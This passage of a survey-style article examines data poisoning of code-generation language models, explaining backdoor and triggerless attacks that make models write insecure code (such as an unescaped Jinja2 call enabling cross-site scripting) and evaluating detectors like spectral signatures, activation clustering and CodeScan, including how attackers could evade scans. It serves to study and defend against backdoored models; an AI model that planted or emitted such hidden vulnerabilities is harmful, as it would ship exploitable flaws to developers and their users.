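# Detecting poisoned training data in code-generation models when the planted vulnerability is unknown

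## How poisoned training data makes a code model write insecure code

A code-generation model is a large language model that completes a developer's unfinished code or writes code from an English description. GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code all use such models. The models learn from existing code, much of it published on the internet by strangers. This makes them vulnerable to data poisoning, in which an attacker places harmful examples in the training data to change what the model learns. A poisoned model still writes sound code for nearly every request, but in a situation the attacker has chosen, it writes code with a security flaw. A developer who trusts that code ships the flaw to users.

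A defender usually does not know which flaw the attacker chose. Some detectors work only if the defender specifies a type of flaw to look for, while others try to work without that information. How well either approach can work depends on the traces the attack leaves in the data and the model.

### From public repositories to a trained model

Language models process text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens so far. The software then picks one, appends it and repeats. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities, to make the text in the training data more probable. This procedure does not distinguish good code from bad. If a certain line appears after a certain kind of opening in enough files, the model will tend to write that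 line after similar openings.

Developers train code models in stages. Pretraining uses a huge and only lightly filtered collection of text and code, and fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set suited to a task. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) attacked the CodeGen models, which Salesforce had trained on mainly natural-language text, then on six programming languages, then on Python code from GitHub, the public site where programmers keep their projects in "repositories". Current recipes have more stages. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed pretraining with fine-tuning on example conversations, then training on preferences between answers, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

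An attacker can get examples into the public part of this data without breaking into anything. The owner of a repository can put anything in it, and people who assemble training sets tend to choose repositories by popularity. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *You Autocomplete Me* that about 600 stars, GitHub's version of likes, put a project among the 5,000 most popular Python repositories in the archive they used, and that some online services sell stars. An attacker can also propose changes to someone else's popular project and hope that its maintainers accept them.

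Researchers disagree about how much poisoned data an attacker can plant this way. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, consider these routes laborious and uncertain, and expect the poisoning rate (the share of training examples that are poisoned) to be very low. An attacker could set the rate by republishing a whole dataset with changes, but Wang and colleagues doubt that many developers would train on a dataset from an unknown source. Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, think practitioners are more careless than that. They add that a fine-tuning set may hold only about a thousand examples, so a few dozen poisoned ones would make up several percent.

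An attacker who tampers with the model itself, which security researchers call model poisoning, does not need any of this. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model to write insecure code for developers who format their code in a certain style. It did so in up to 95% of cases for one type of flaw. In their scenario, the attacker then publishes the model as safe. The victim cannot inspect the training data because they never receive it, but testing the finished model might help.

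### One web page, written two ways

Suppose a developer is using Flask, a widely used Python web framework, to write the function that shows a user's profile page. The function reads a user name from the visitor's request and has to insert it into an HTML template. The developer lets the model complete the code from there. Aghakhani and colleagues used this as their running example, and Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) reused it in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* to explain their detector, CodeScan.

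An unpoisoned model writes a call to `render_template()`, a Flask function that fills in the template using the Jinja2 engine. By default, this function escapes characters with a special meaning in HTML, such as angle brackets, so that browsers display them as plain text. The poisoned model writes `jinja2.Template().render()`, which calls Jinja2 directly and leaves escaping off. Both versions produce the same page for a user name like "Maria". But if someone submits a user name that contains a script, the first version shows visitors the script as text, while the second lets their browsers run it. The script can then, for instance, steal the cookies that keep visitors logged in.

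This flaw is cross-site scripting, listed as CWE-79 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weakness types. Each type is a vulnerability family. The payload is the insecure code that the attacker wants the model to write, in this case the direct Jinja2 call. This call is valid Python and does what the developer asked for, so a test that checks only whether the page appears will pass.

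The attacker can tie the payload to the task in two ways. In a backdoor, the model writes the payload only when the prompt also contains a trigger, such as a particular comment near the top of the file. In triggerless poisoning, the task alone is enough, because the model has learned the payload as its usual way to finish a Flask page. The table shows what each model writes if the attack works perfectly. A clean prompt is one without a trigger.

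| Model | Flask page, clean prompt | Flask page, trigger in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | `render_template()` | `render_template()` |
| Backdoored | `render_template()` | `jinja2.Template().render()` |
| Poisoned without a trigger | `jinja2.Template().render()` | `jinja2.Template().render()` |

Neither attack shows when a developer asks for a function that sorts a list. To catch either one by testing, a tester has to request the kind of code the attack targets, and for the backdoored model the prompt must also contain the trigger. The triggerless model is easier to catch by testing, since anyone who requests a Flask page and reads the answer carefully can spot the payload.

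In the training data, an attack without a trigger is harder to detect than a backdoor. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, writes a clean training example as a pair (*x*<sub>c</sub>, *y*<sub>c</sub>), where *x*<sub>c</sub> describes a task and *y*<sub>c</sub> is secure code for it. The poisoned example, (*x*<sub>c</sub>, *y*<sub>p</sub>), pairs the same description with insecure code that does the same job. Because the description is unchanged, it contains no strange word or marker to search for. A backdoor's training examples normally need such a feature, because the model has to learn what to react to.

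However, that feature can look ordinary, and in the following attacks the victim supplies the trigger just by working as usual. Schuster and colleagues tied some of their attacks to text that already appears throughout one organisation's files, such as a copyright line. Hu and colleagues used file paths that contain the name of the AI company Anthropic, and Tran and colleagues used a formatting style instead of a string.

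Papers differ on what counts as a trigger. Schuster and colleagues call the coding situation itself the trigger, so a programmer about to choose an encryption setting has "triggered" the attack. In the CodeScan paper, a trigger is something in addition to the task. Under this narrower definition, the basic attack of Schuster and colleagues is triggerless poisoning.

### The attacks that detectors still face

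Most detection experiments reuse a handful of attacks published between 2020 and 2024, which are old by the field's standards. Researchers designed several of these attacks to evade methods that would have caught the previous one.

Aghakhani and colleagues gave the name SIMPLE to the method of Schuster and colleagues. It puts the payload in the training files as ordinary code, where a static analyser, a program that searches code for known flaws without running it, can find it. Schuster and colleagues demonstrated the method with mistakes that programmers already make, such as using an outdated encryption mode called ECB. In a model-poisoning version of the attack, ECB went from never being one completion model's top suggestion to always being it.

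Aghakhani and colleagues then devised COVERT and TrojanPuzzle. COVERT hides the payload from analysers that look only at executable code by placing it in comments and documentation, which the model is still trained on. TrojanPuzzle also hides it from a plain text search, since no poisoned file contains the whole payload. This extra concealment makes the attack succeed less often, and only when the victim's own code happens to contain the missing piece.

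*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeBreaker, which disguises insecure code in a form that static analysers and reviewers such as GPT-4 failed to recognise. The model reproduces this disguise in its suggestions. COVERT and TrojanPuzzle hide their payloads only in the training data, so a developer can still catch them by scanning the model's suggestions.

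The attack by Cotroneo and colleagues replaces secure code with insecure code and leaves the task description unchanged. This leaves no sign of tampering, because each poisoned pair of description and code looks like the work of a programmer who didn't know the code was insecure, and such code is common in public repositories.

Detection research in 2026 still tests against these attacks. For CodeScan, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned more recent models with SIMPLE, COVERT, TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker, most of them both with and without a trigger. The attacks covered three vulnerability families: cross-site scripting, disabled certificate checks, and programs that accept connections on every network interface. They tested 117 models, including clean ones for comparison. A year earlier, Improta used an enlarged version of Cotroneo and colleagues' data. Reusing attacks and data makes results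 easier to compare, but a detector that handles familiar attacks has not yet been tested against one designed to evade it. CodeBreaker and CodeScan also share a first author, Shenao Yan. Some of the disguises are now outdated as well, since the CodeScan team found that newer models such as GPT-5 recognise CodeBreaker payloads that had got past GPT-4.

### How many examples an attacker needs

Schuster and colleagues put at least 800 poisoned files into a corpus drawn from 2,800 repositories. Aghakhani and colleagues used 160, which made up 0.2% of the 80,000 files on which they fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters. They then had the model complete code for four vulnerability families, with ten completions per prompt. The model wrote the payload at least once for 41.88% of the prompts under SIMPLE, 41.25% under COVERT and 20.42% under TrojanPuzzle. These percentages are attack success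 rates, the share of targeted prompts for which the model writes the payload. A developer who looks at a single suggestion runs a smaller risk, because one bad completion in ten counts as a success here.

Cross-site scripting was the hardest of the four vulnerabilities to plant. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the payload, which they found only seven times in 18,310 public repositories. It is harder to train a model to write a line it has rarely seen. Another vulnerability, path traversal (CWE-22), lets an outsider reach files that should be off limits. Before poisoning, the model already wrote the targeted path traversal flaw at least once for 12.5% of the prompts, so an insecure suggestion is weak evidence of an attack.

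When the fine-tuning set is small, a few poisoned examples can make a model write insecure code often. Cotroneo and colleagues poisoned 20 examples, 2.9% of their training set, and found insecure code in up to 41% of the relevant outputs. With 40 poisoned examples, a little under 6% of the set, the figure reached up to 81%. Without the poison, the same models wrote no insecure code for those prompts. In the two pretrained models, poisoning barely changed the general quality of the code. However, the dataset had only 823 descriptions, and the more vulnerable of the two pretrained models had 220 million parameters, far fewer than the models people use today.

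Whether such numbers carry over to large models depends on whether the attacker must poison a certain share of the training data or a certain number of documents. If it is a share, the largest models are harder to poison because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more data, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250.

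A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the set for the largest. The poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model, but the attack was no less effective. When Souly and colleagues raised the number of clean examples in fine-tuning from 1,000 to 100,000, a given number of poisoned examples also worked about as well as before.

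Wang and colleagues found something similar in models that summarise code in English. Twenty poisoned examples among 454,451, or 0.004%, were enough to plant a backdoor that made the models produce one fixed sentence. Batch size also mattered. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, one model trained on one example at a time learned a simple backdoor that worked more than 30% of the time, but it did not learn the backdoor at all with larger batches.

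Gibberish and a fixed sentence are among the easiest things for a model to learn. Insecure code has to fit the program around it, and 250 documents may not be enough to teach that. Some evidence also suggests that larger models are harder to poison. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) reported that, in fine-tuning on the Emotion dataset, the share of poisoned data needed was 3% for a model with 7 billion parameters, 5% for one with 13 billion, and 10% for one with 30 billion. The clean data was the same for all three, so the number of poisoned examples rose too. Souly and colleagues did many more runs and covered both stages of training, so their results are the better guide. But they observed a near-constant number of poisoned examples for a few simple behaviours, and this may not hold for others.

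In the newest result, from October 2026, Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining data, which totalled 100 billion tokens. They then put their models through full clean training, a step that Souly and colleagues had left out. The backdoor made a command-line agent download and run the attacker's script. Hu and colleagues counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced a bad command. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, with file paths as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. All three models saw the same amount of poison, so the larger ones were easier to attack.

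With less poison, the effect nearly vanished. In a single run of the largest model, with a rare string as the trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, the success rate after all the clean training was 1.4%, even though ten times fewer documents had been enough for gibberish. An attacker with millions of potential victims might still find 1.4% acceptable. The payload was again a fixed string, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether anyone could plant subtle vulnerabilities, fitted to each program, as durably. The evidence that a small number of poisoned examples is enough to produce insecure code comes from fine-tuning, where the number ranges from 20 to a few hundred.

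### Scoring a detector

When few files are poisoned, detecting them is hard, and so is scoring a detector. The fine-tuning set of Aghakhani and colleagues, for example, has 160 poisoned files among 80,000. A hypothetical detector run on that set might produce the following results.

| | Detector flags the file | Detector passes the file | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Clean | 480 | 79,360 | 79,840 |

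Precision is the share of flagged files that really are poisoned: 120 / (120 + 480) = 0.20. Recall is the share of poisoned files that the detector flags: 120 / 160 = 0.75. The F1 score combines the two in their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.32. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two ingredients, so a detector cannot buy a good F1 with high recall alone. The false positive rate is the share of clean files that the detector wrongly flags: 480 / 79,840, or 0.6%.

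Four out of five of the detector's alarms are false, even though its false positive rate is only 0.6%, because clean files outnumber poisoned ones by about 500 to one. Accuracy would be even more misleading, since this detector classifies 99.4% of the files correctly and one that never flagged anything would classify 99.8% correctly.

The same four measures mean something different in papers that test whole models. In Improta's experiments, a detector classifies individual training examples. This requires access to the training data, and the remedy is to delete the flagged examples and retrain. CodeScan tests whether a finished model is poisoned, which only requires sending prompts to the model and reading its answers. The remedy is to reject the model, since flagging a model does not show which training examples poisoned it.

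The share of poisoned items differs just as much between tests. The CodeScan tests included 84 poisoned and 27 clean models of about 7 billion parameters. A scanner that flagged all of these models would have a precision of 0.76, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.86. To guard against this, Yan and colleagues count a detection only if the scanner also recovers a payload with the right flaw, and they report the false positive rate on clean models separately. An F1 from such a test can't be meaningfully ranked against one from a search through 80,000 files.

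The same recall has different consequences for a detector of training examples and a scanner of whole models. Suppose each has a recall of 0.9. If the attacker planted 250 documents, the detector leaves 25, fewer than the 100 that failed in the gibberish experiment. If the attacker expected a filter and planted 2,500, it leaves 250, which were enough in that experiment. The scanner misses one poisoned model in ten, and that model goes into use with its payload intact.

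## What the defender may not know, and why it matters

Papers on poisoning detection often state that a method needs no prior knowledge of the attack, which can mean several things. A defender may not know the vulnerability family, the trigger, the form of the payload or the poisoning rate, and most methods can work without some of this information but not all of it. A family-specified detector requires the defender to name a vulnerability family to look for, while a family-agnostic detector does not, though it may rely on other assumptions about the attack.

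### Four unknowns

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, introduced KillBadCode, a training data filter that defenders can use without knowing the vulnerability family, the type of trigger or the poisoning rate. It looks for tokens that make code less predictable and removes the files that contain them. However, it can only find triggers, and only those that look out of place, such as an inserted line that never runs. If an attacker poisoned Flask pages without a trigger, the filter would have only the Jinja2 call to find, which is ordinary Python.

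Yan and colleagues' CodeScan does not require the defender to know the trigger. It sends ordinary prompts to the model and looks for insecure code that recurs in the answers, so it can also catch poisoning that has no trigger. But the defender must name the vulnerability family and supply prompts for which an unpoisoned model writes secure code. The experiments used 20 prompts per family.

An experiment's setup can also give a detection method information that a defender may lack. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to recover an unknown trigger from about 800 backdoored language models built for the study, none with insecure code as the payload. The best method tried about 24,000 random tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour followed. But Hughes and colleagues had added the real trigger to the list, and they inserted every candidate where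 the trigger had appeared in training. The experiment therefore shows that a trigger stands out when tried in the right place. A defender could perhaps try every token in a vocabulary, but could not try every possible phrase.

The form of the payload matters because programmers can write the same flaw in many ways. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues scan language models without knowing the trigger or the payload, but they built their scanner mainly for attacks whose payload is the same text for every prompt. A fixed slogan fits that description better than the Jinja2 payload, whose file and variable names change with the surrounding program. Yan and colleagues add that BAIT still relies on the family assumption when used on code, because someone has to choose prompts for the coding task under attack.

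CodeScan tolerates renaming because it compares the answers' grammatical structure, represented as an abstract syntax tree (AST), with names and values blanked out. But it relied on knowledge of the payload for one family of vulnerabilities, in which programs accept connections on every network interface. Clean models often write `s.bind("", 0)`, which has this flaw, because the line is common in tutorials. To avoid false alarms, Yan and colleagues told the language model that judges the code to ignore that line. This was safe because they knew that their own payloads looked different. A real defender would not know that, and an attacker could use the exempted line as the payload, though the attacker would gain little by teaching a model to do something it already does.

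The poisoning rate matters most to methods that compare training examples with each other. Spectral signatures, one of the methods Improta tested, scores each example by how unusual its internal representation in the model is, then treats the highest-scoring examples as poisoned. The defender doesn't have to name a vulnerability family but does have to decide how many examples to discard, which amounts to guessing the rate. The method also needs enough poisoned examples to form a visible pattern. A static analyser checks each file separately, so the rate doesn't affect whether it flags a given file, but it can flag only flaws that someone has written a rule for.

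No detector can work without any assumptions. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that, for image classifiers, a defender who assumes nothing about the clean data or the attack cannot tell a backdoor from any other pattern. They pasted hats onto training photos of cats without changing any labels, and adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the model towards answering "cat". Clean data also contain rare combinations, so nothing about a cat in a hat marks the photo as an attack. A tennis ball worked as a trigger without any poisoning. The argument seems at least as true of code, since public repositories are full of insecure habits that nobody planted.

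They also describe how common assumptions fail. If a defence relies on poisoned examples standing apart in the model's internal representations, an attacker can design examples that blend in. If it relies on the trigger being small or simple, it misses a trigger such as a hat. They propose assuming instead that the trigger affects the model more strongly than any other feature in the data. An attacker can break this assumption only by using a trigger with a weaker effect than some feature already in the data. This suggests comparing assumptions by how much an attacker loses by breaking them.

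### Three kinds of access

A defender's options also depend on what they can inspect. A company that trains its own model has the training data and can filter it before training. Someone who downloads an open model usually gets the weights but not the data. A customer who uses a model over the internet sees only its outputs. *ICLScan* points out that most backdoor defences for language models need the weights or heavy computation, and so are of little use to such customers. Access to outputs also varies. CodeScan needs only the text of the answers, while BAIT needs the probability of each possible next token, which a provider may not reveal.

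Defenders often lack the training data. An attacker may have deleted it, as Hughes and colleagues note, and in the attack by Tran and colleagues the victim never receives it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft for this situation. It needs the model's files but no information about the trigger or payload. It assumes that a trigger exists and that the model has memorised some of the poisoned examples, and the signals it uses were weaker when the payload was insecure code than when it was a fixed sentence.

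Some methods also need trusted material. Sun and colleagues' method requires a few clean code samples, which they expect defenders to take from reputable datasets or generate with a language model. Hughes and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that defenders have trusted datasets or a known-clean version of the same model. The disagreement may be partly about quantity, since a few samples are easier to vouch for than a whole dataset or a second model.

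Checks on a deployed model avoid some of these problems. During a backdoor attack, the developer's prompt contains the trigger, and someone tracing an incident already has the payload. The table shows what the other types of detector need.

| Detector | Access | Family | Trigger | Form of the payload | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier search in internal representations | Training data and a model trained on it | Not needed | May be unknown, but having one helps | May be unknown, but must leave a distinct trace | Defender must guess it; very little poison is hard to see |
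| Search for unnatural code | Training data and some clean code | Not needed | May be unknown, but must exist and look out of place | Not needed | Not needed |
| Static analyser | Code from the training data or the model | No name needed, but a rule must cover it | Needed only to draw the payload out of a backdoored model | Must match a rule | Not needed |
| Language model as code reviewer | Code from the training data or the model | Optional | Needed only to draw the payload out of a backdoored model | Reviewer must recognise it as insecure | Not needed |
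| Scan for fixed outputs | Outputs with token probabilities | No name needed in general, but prompts for code must suit the attacked task | Not needed | Nearly the same text every time | May be unknown, but high enough to teach the payload |
| Trigger reconstruction | Weights | Not needed | May be unknown, but must exist | May be unknown; a fixed text is easiest | May be unknown, but the model must memorise some examples |
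| Scan for a named family | Outputs as text | Defender must name it and supply prompts | Not needed | Same structure in many answers, and recognisably insecure | May be unknown, but high enough to teach the payload |

### The argument for leaving the family unnamed

The case for family-agnostic detection rests on four premises:

1. The attacker chooses the vulnerability family, and the defender does not know the choice.
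2. There are far more families than a defender will scan for.
3. A clean result from a family-specified scan covers only the families scanned.
4. An attacker who knows or guesses the defender's list can choose a family outside it.

If all four hold, a scan for specified vulnerability families cannot by itself show that a model is unpoisoned, and it gives attackers a reason to plant vulnerabilities from the families it leaves out.

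Some payloads are harder to plant than others, as Aghakhani and colleagues found with cross-site scripting, but the attacker still has many options.

MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026) put the number of weaknesses at 956 on 28 October 2026, up from 808 in MITRE's *CWE Version 3.4 Now Available* (2019). The catalogue's 1,477 entries also include headings and views that only organise the weaknesses. Not all 956 weaknesses are relevant here, because some concern hardware and will never appear in a Python web application.

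In another way, the number of weaknesses understates how much a defender has to check. When Yan and colleagues scanned for cross-site scripting, they looked for direct use of Jinja2 and took their prompts from code that would normally continue with `render_template()`. A model that had learned to write the same flaw in a different web framework might pass such a scan. A defender would need a list of coding tasks and libraries, which could be much longer than the list of weaknesses.

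A clean result covers only the vulnerability families scanned. Yan and colleagues classify a model as clean "with respect to" the vulnerability in question. Some defenders will choose which families to scan from a public list. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) promotes one each year, most recently in *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). Cross-site scripting ranked first and SQL injection second, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities*. A defender who scanned for all 25 would cover 2.6% of the CWE catalogue, and an attacker can read the same list and choose a weakness that isn't on it.

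### How far prioritising goes

Yan and colleagues reply that security audits always work like this. Auditors focus on a limited number of serious, well-understood flaws, and nobody expects them to check for everything. They add that poisoning attacks usually target established vulnerabilities because these activate reliably. They say they want to find out whether a model is biased towards known kinds of flaw, and they do not cover uncommon or newly discovered ones.

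Much of this is sensible, because a defender can extend the list without redesigning the scanner. Yan and colleagues added path traversal and unsafe deserialisation, in which a program loads data in a way that can run hidden code, and CodeScan flagged all six models they had poisoned with these flaws. An attacker also has to plant the poison before the scan and may not know what the list will contain.

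A secret scan list offers only limited protection. Suppose 100 vulnerability families are worth planting, and the defender scans for 20 of them, picked at random. Even a perfect scanner would then have only a 20% chance of catching an attacker who planted one flaw, or 36% if the attacker planted two flaws from different families.

An ordinary audit that checks for the most common mistakes catches a good share of all mistakes, because programmers do not make them with the auditor's checks in mind. The same approach is less reliable against poisoned training data, because an attacker can plant a vulnerability that the auditor does not check for.

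The claim about reliable activation also has little support. Yan and colleagues cite three papers, all by researchers who devised the attacks themselves. These papers show that attacks that plant well-known flaws work, which is not evidence that attacks that plant obscure ones fail. Cross-site scripting is one of the best-known flaws, yet it was the hardest one for Aghakhani and colleagues to plant. If this was because the payload was rare, as they think, then success depends on how common the particular line of code is, and an attacker could look for a common line that belongs to an unlisted family.

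Yan and colleagues tested attackers who adapt to their scanner. In one model, they varied the share of poisoned examples for cross-site scripting from less than 0.2% to 5%. They found no share at which the attack succeeded often and the scan missed it.

A later test mixed three differently written payloads for the same flaw. CodeScan missed one but found the other two, and finding one is enough to reject a model. The attack was also weaker, since even with five attempts per prompt, the model wrote the missed payload for only two of the test prompts.

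Disguising the payload worked better for the attacker. Yan and colleagues used GPT-5 to rewrite the Jinja2 payload until GPT-5 models either reported the wrong flaw or found none. CodeScan still recovered the code, but only after the researchers gave it the payload's first token. They then had to judge the result by hand because they had no automatic analyser strong enough.

In all these experiments the attacker stayed within a family on the list. CodeScan flags a model only when it finds the named flaw, so it would miss a flaw from an unlisted family. Lowering the poisoning rate or scattering the payload to evade the scanner made the attack weaker. Switching to an unlisted family may have no such drawback, or it may mean settling for a flaw that is harder to plant or to exploit. Yan and colleagues did not measure this. Their reply is a good reason to scan for well-known families first, but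 not to think that a model with a clean result is free of other flaws.

### Testing whether a detector is agnostic

A truly family-agnostic detector would close this gap. It is hard to tell from a detector's description whether it is agnostic, because it can contain knowledge of particular families implicitly. For example, a static analyser takes no family as input, but its rules cover only the flaws its developers anticipated. Researchers can also tune a threshold on a few attacks and end up with a detector that works only on similar ones.

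One way to test whether a detector can catch an unknown vulnerability is to exclude one family of vulnerabilities from everything used to build the detector, including its training examples, rules and thresholds. Researchers then measure the finished detector on that family alone and repeat the procedure for each of the others. They also need to report the false positive rate, since a detector that flags everything would catch every held-out family.

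What a held-out test shows about a detector depends on what was held out. In *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models*, Ghannoum and Ghafari (2025) trained their detector, CodeGarrison, with one attack technique left out at a time, and its accuracy on the missing technique ranged from 60.9% to 95.1%. But these techniques rename variables or add code that does nothing, and none plants a security flaw. The experiment therefore measured how well CodeGarrison handles an unfamiliar technique, but not how any detector would handle an unfamiliar vulnerability family. The two families that Yan and colleagues added don't answer that question either, because the scanner still received each family's name and matching prompts.

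When an attacker can choose which family to use, a detector's lowest recall on any family matters more than its average. Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.95 on nine held-out families and 0.10 on a tenth. Its average recall is 0.865, but an attacker who knows about the tenth family will use it and get caught 10% of the time.

When the detector is a language model that reviews code, a proper held-out test may be impossible. The model has probably read the whole CWE catalogue, and a researcher who rents access to it cannot remove one family of weaknesses from its training data. The 16 weaknesses that MITRE added in October 2026 are newer than most models' training data, but a new entry may describe an old mistake that the model has already seen.

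A held-out family is also only new to the detector, whereas a real attacker may design the attack to evade it. The benchmark in *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some methods tested on the benchmark could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoors.

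## Looking for outliers in the model's internal representations

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. These vectors are the model's internal representations, or activations, and they tend to be similar for texts that the model processes in similar ways. A defender who has the training data can train a model on it and look for examples whose vectors are far from the rest. The defender doesn't need to know what kind of vulnerability was planted, because the search doesn't check whether the code is insecure. But it works only if the poisoned examples have unusual vectors, and in experiments on code they often do not.

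### Spectral signatures

Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry introduced spectral signatures for image classifiers in 2018. The method has six steps:

1. Train the model on the whole suspect dataset, including any poison.
2. Run each training example through the trained model and record a vector *r*<sub>i</sub> from one layer. A code model produces a vector for every token, so the defender has to combine them, for instance by averaging.
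3. Calculate the mean *m* of all the vectors and subtract it from each one.
4. Find the direction in which the centred vectors vary most. It is a vector *v* of length 1, known as the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred vectors.
5. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction: *s*<sub>i</sub> = ((*r*<sub>i</sub> − *m*) · *v*)².
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain the model on the rest.

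In the last step, the defender usually guesses an upper limit on the poisoning rate and removes 1.5 times that share of the examples. With 10,000 examples and a guess of 2%, the defender removes 300.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the scoring works. Suppose there are six training examples, one of them poisoned, and the mean of their vectors is (2, 3).

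| Example | Vector | Vector minus mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A | (1, 1) | (−1, −2) | 1 |
| Clean B | (1, 2) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Clean C | (1, 3) | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| Clean D | (1, 4) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| Clean E | (1, 5) | (−1, 2) | 1 |
| Poisoned | (7, 3) | (5, 0) | 25 |

The squares of the centred first numbers add up to 30, and those of the second numbers to 10. The two numbers are uncorrelated, so the direction of greatest variation is that of the first number, *v* = (1, 0). The poisoned example scores 25 and every clean one scores 1.

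Suppose the clean examples differ twice as much in the second number, perhaps because it reflects the length of the program. The squares of the second numbers then add up to 40, which is more than the 30 for the first numbers, so *v* becomes (0, 1). The clean examples score 16, 4, 0, 4 and 16, while the poisoned one scores 0. A defender who removes the highest-scoring example therefore removes a clean one and keeps the poisoned one, even though the poisoned example is as far from the mean as before.

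This is a particular danger with code, which varies in many ways that have nothing to do with poisoning. The original method ran separately on each class of images, so it compared each image only with others that had the same label. Code-generation data has no such labels, so the method has to deal with all the variation in the dataset at once.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted the method to code in 2022 by using the top *k* singular vectors instead of one. The score becomes the sum of the squared projections:

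*s*<sub>i</sub> = ((*r*<sub>i</sub> − *m*) · *v*<sub>1</sub>)² + … + ((*r*<sub>i</sub> − *m*) · *v*<sub>k</sub>)².

With *k* = 2, the clean examples in the stretched version score 17, 5, 1, 5 and 17, and the poisoned one again scores highest, at 25. But each added direction also adds ordinary variation to the scores. If *k* equals the number of dimensions, the score is just the squared distance from the mean. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi got better results with *k* = 10 than with *k* = 1 on models that predict a function's name, and later researchers mostly copied their choice of 10.

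### Activation clustering

Activation clustering starts from the same kind of vectors but sorts them into two groups. The defender records activations from the last hidden layer and compresses them to a few dimensions, since distances between very long vectors are a poor guide to which examples belong together. The defender can compress them with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation, or t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring points close together.

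A clustering algorithm then divides the points into two groups. K-means assigns each point to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Agglomerative clustering starts with each point as its own group and keeps merging the closest groups until two remain. The defender usually treats the smaller group as poisoned, though in some versions only if it is below a certain size.

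The defender does not have to guess the poisoning rate, but k-means with two centres returns two groups even when there is no poison. It would split the five clean examples from the table if given only those.

### Insecure code without a trigger

Improta tested both methods against triggerless poisoning in three models that write Python from an English description. The training set had 1,200 examples, up to 20% of them poisoned. The models were CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, the last two with about 220 million parameters each.

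The table shows the precision of spectral signatures. For comparison, flagging examples at random would give a precision equal to the poisoning rate.

| Poisoning rate | Random flagging | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ | AST-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 15% | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The method clearly beat chance at every poisoning rate only on CodeT5+. It never clearly beat chance on CodeBERT, and at 20% poisoning its choices were far worse than random, so the poisoned examples must have been less unusual than the clean ones. Improta suspects that CodeBERT's representations are too weak to separate poisoned examples from clean ones, since CodeBERT was also by far the worst of the three models at writing code.

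The best F1 score for spectral signatures was 0.34, on CodeT5+ at 20% poisoning, where the method found a quarter of the poisoned samples. Flagging the entire dataset would have scored 0.33. At 5% poisoning, which is closer to a realistic attack, the best F1 was 0.19.

Activation clustering reached an F1 of 0.40 on AST-T5, again at 20% poisoning. Improta tried both compression methods with both clustering algorithms, and no combination was consistently the best. With CodeT5+ and clean data, K-means with t-SNE wrongly flagged 61% of the examples as poisoned, while PCA with agglomerative clustering flagged only 1%. A defender who doesn't know whether the data contain poison has no obvious way to tell which result to trust.

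The models and dataset were small, and larger models may represent code in ways that make insecure examples easier to separate. But a static analyser did better on the same examples, so the data were not too hard for every detector.

### Backdoors made from near-copies

Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, got much better results from spectral signatures. They also tested code generation, using a 350-million-parameter CodeGen model that completes Python files. All ten of their attacks used a trigger, such as a licence comment, and poisoned a little over 2% of the training data.

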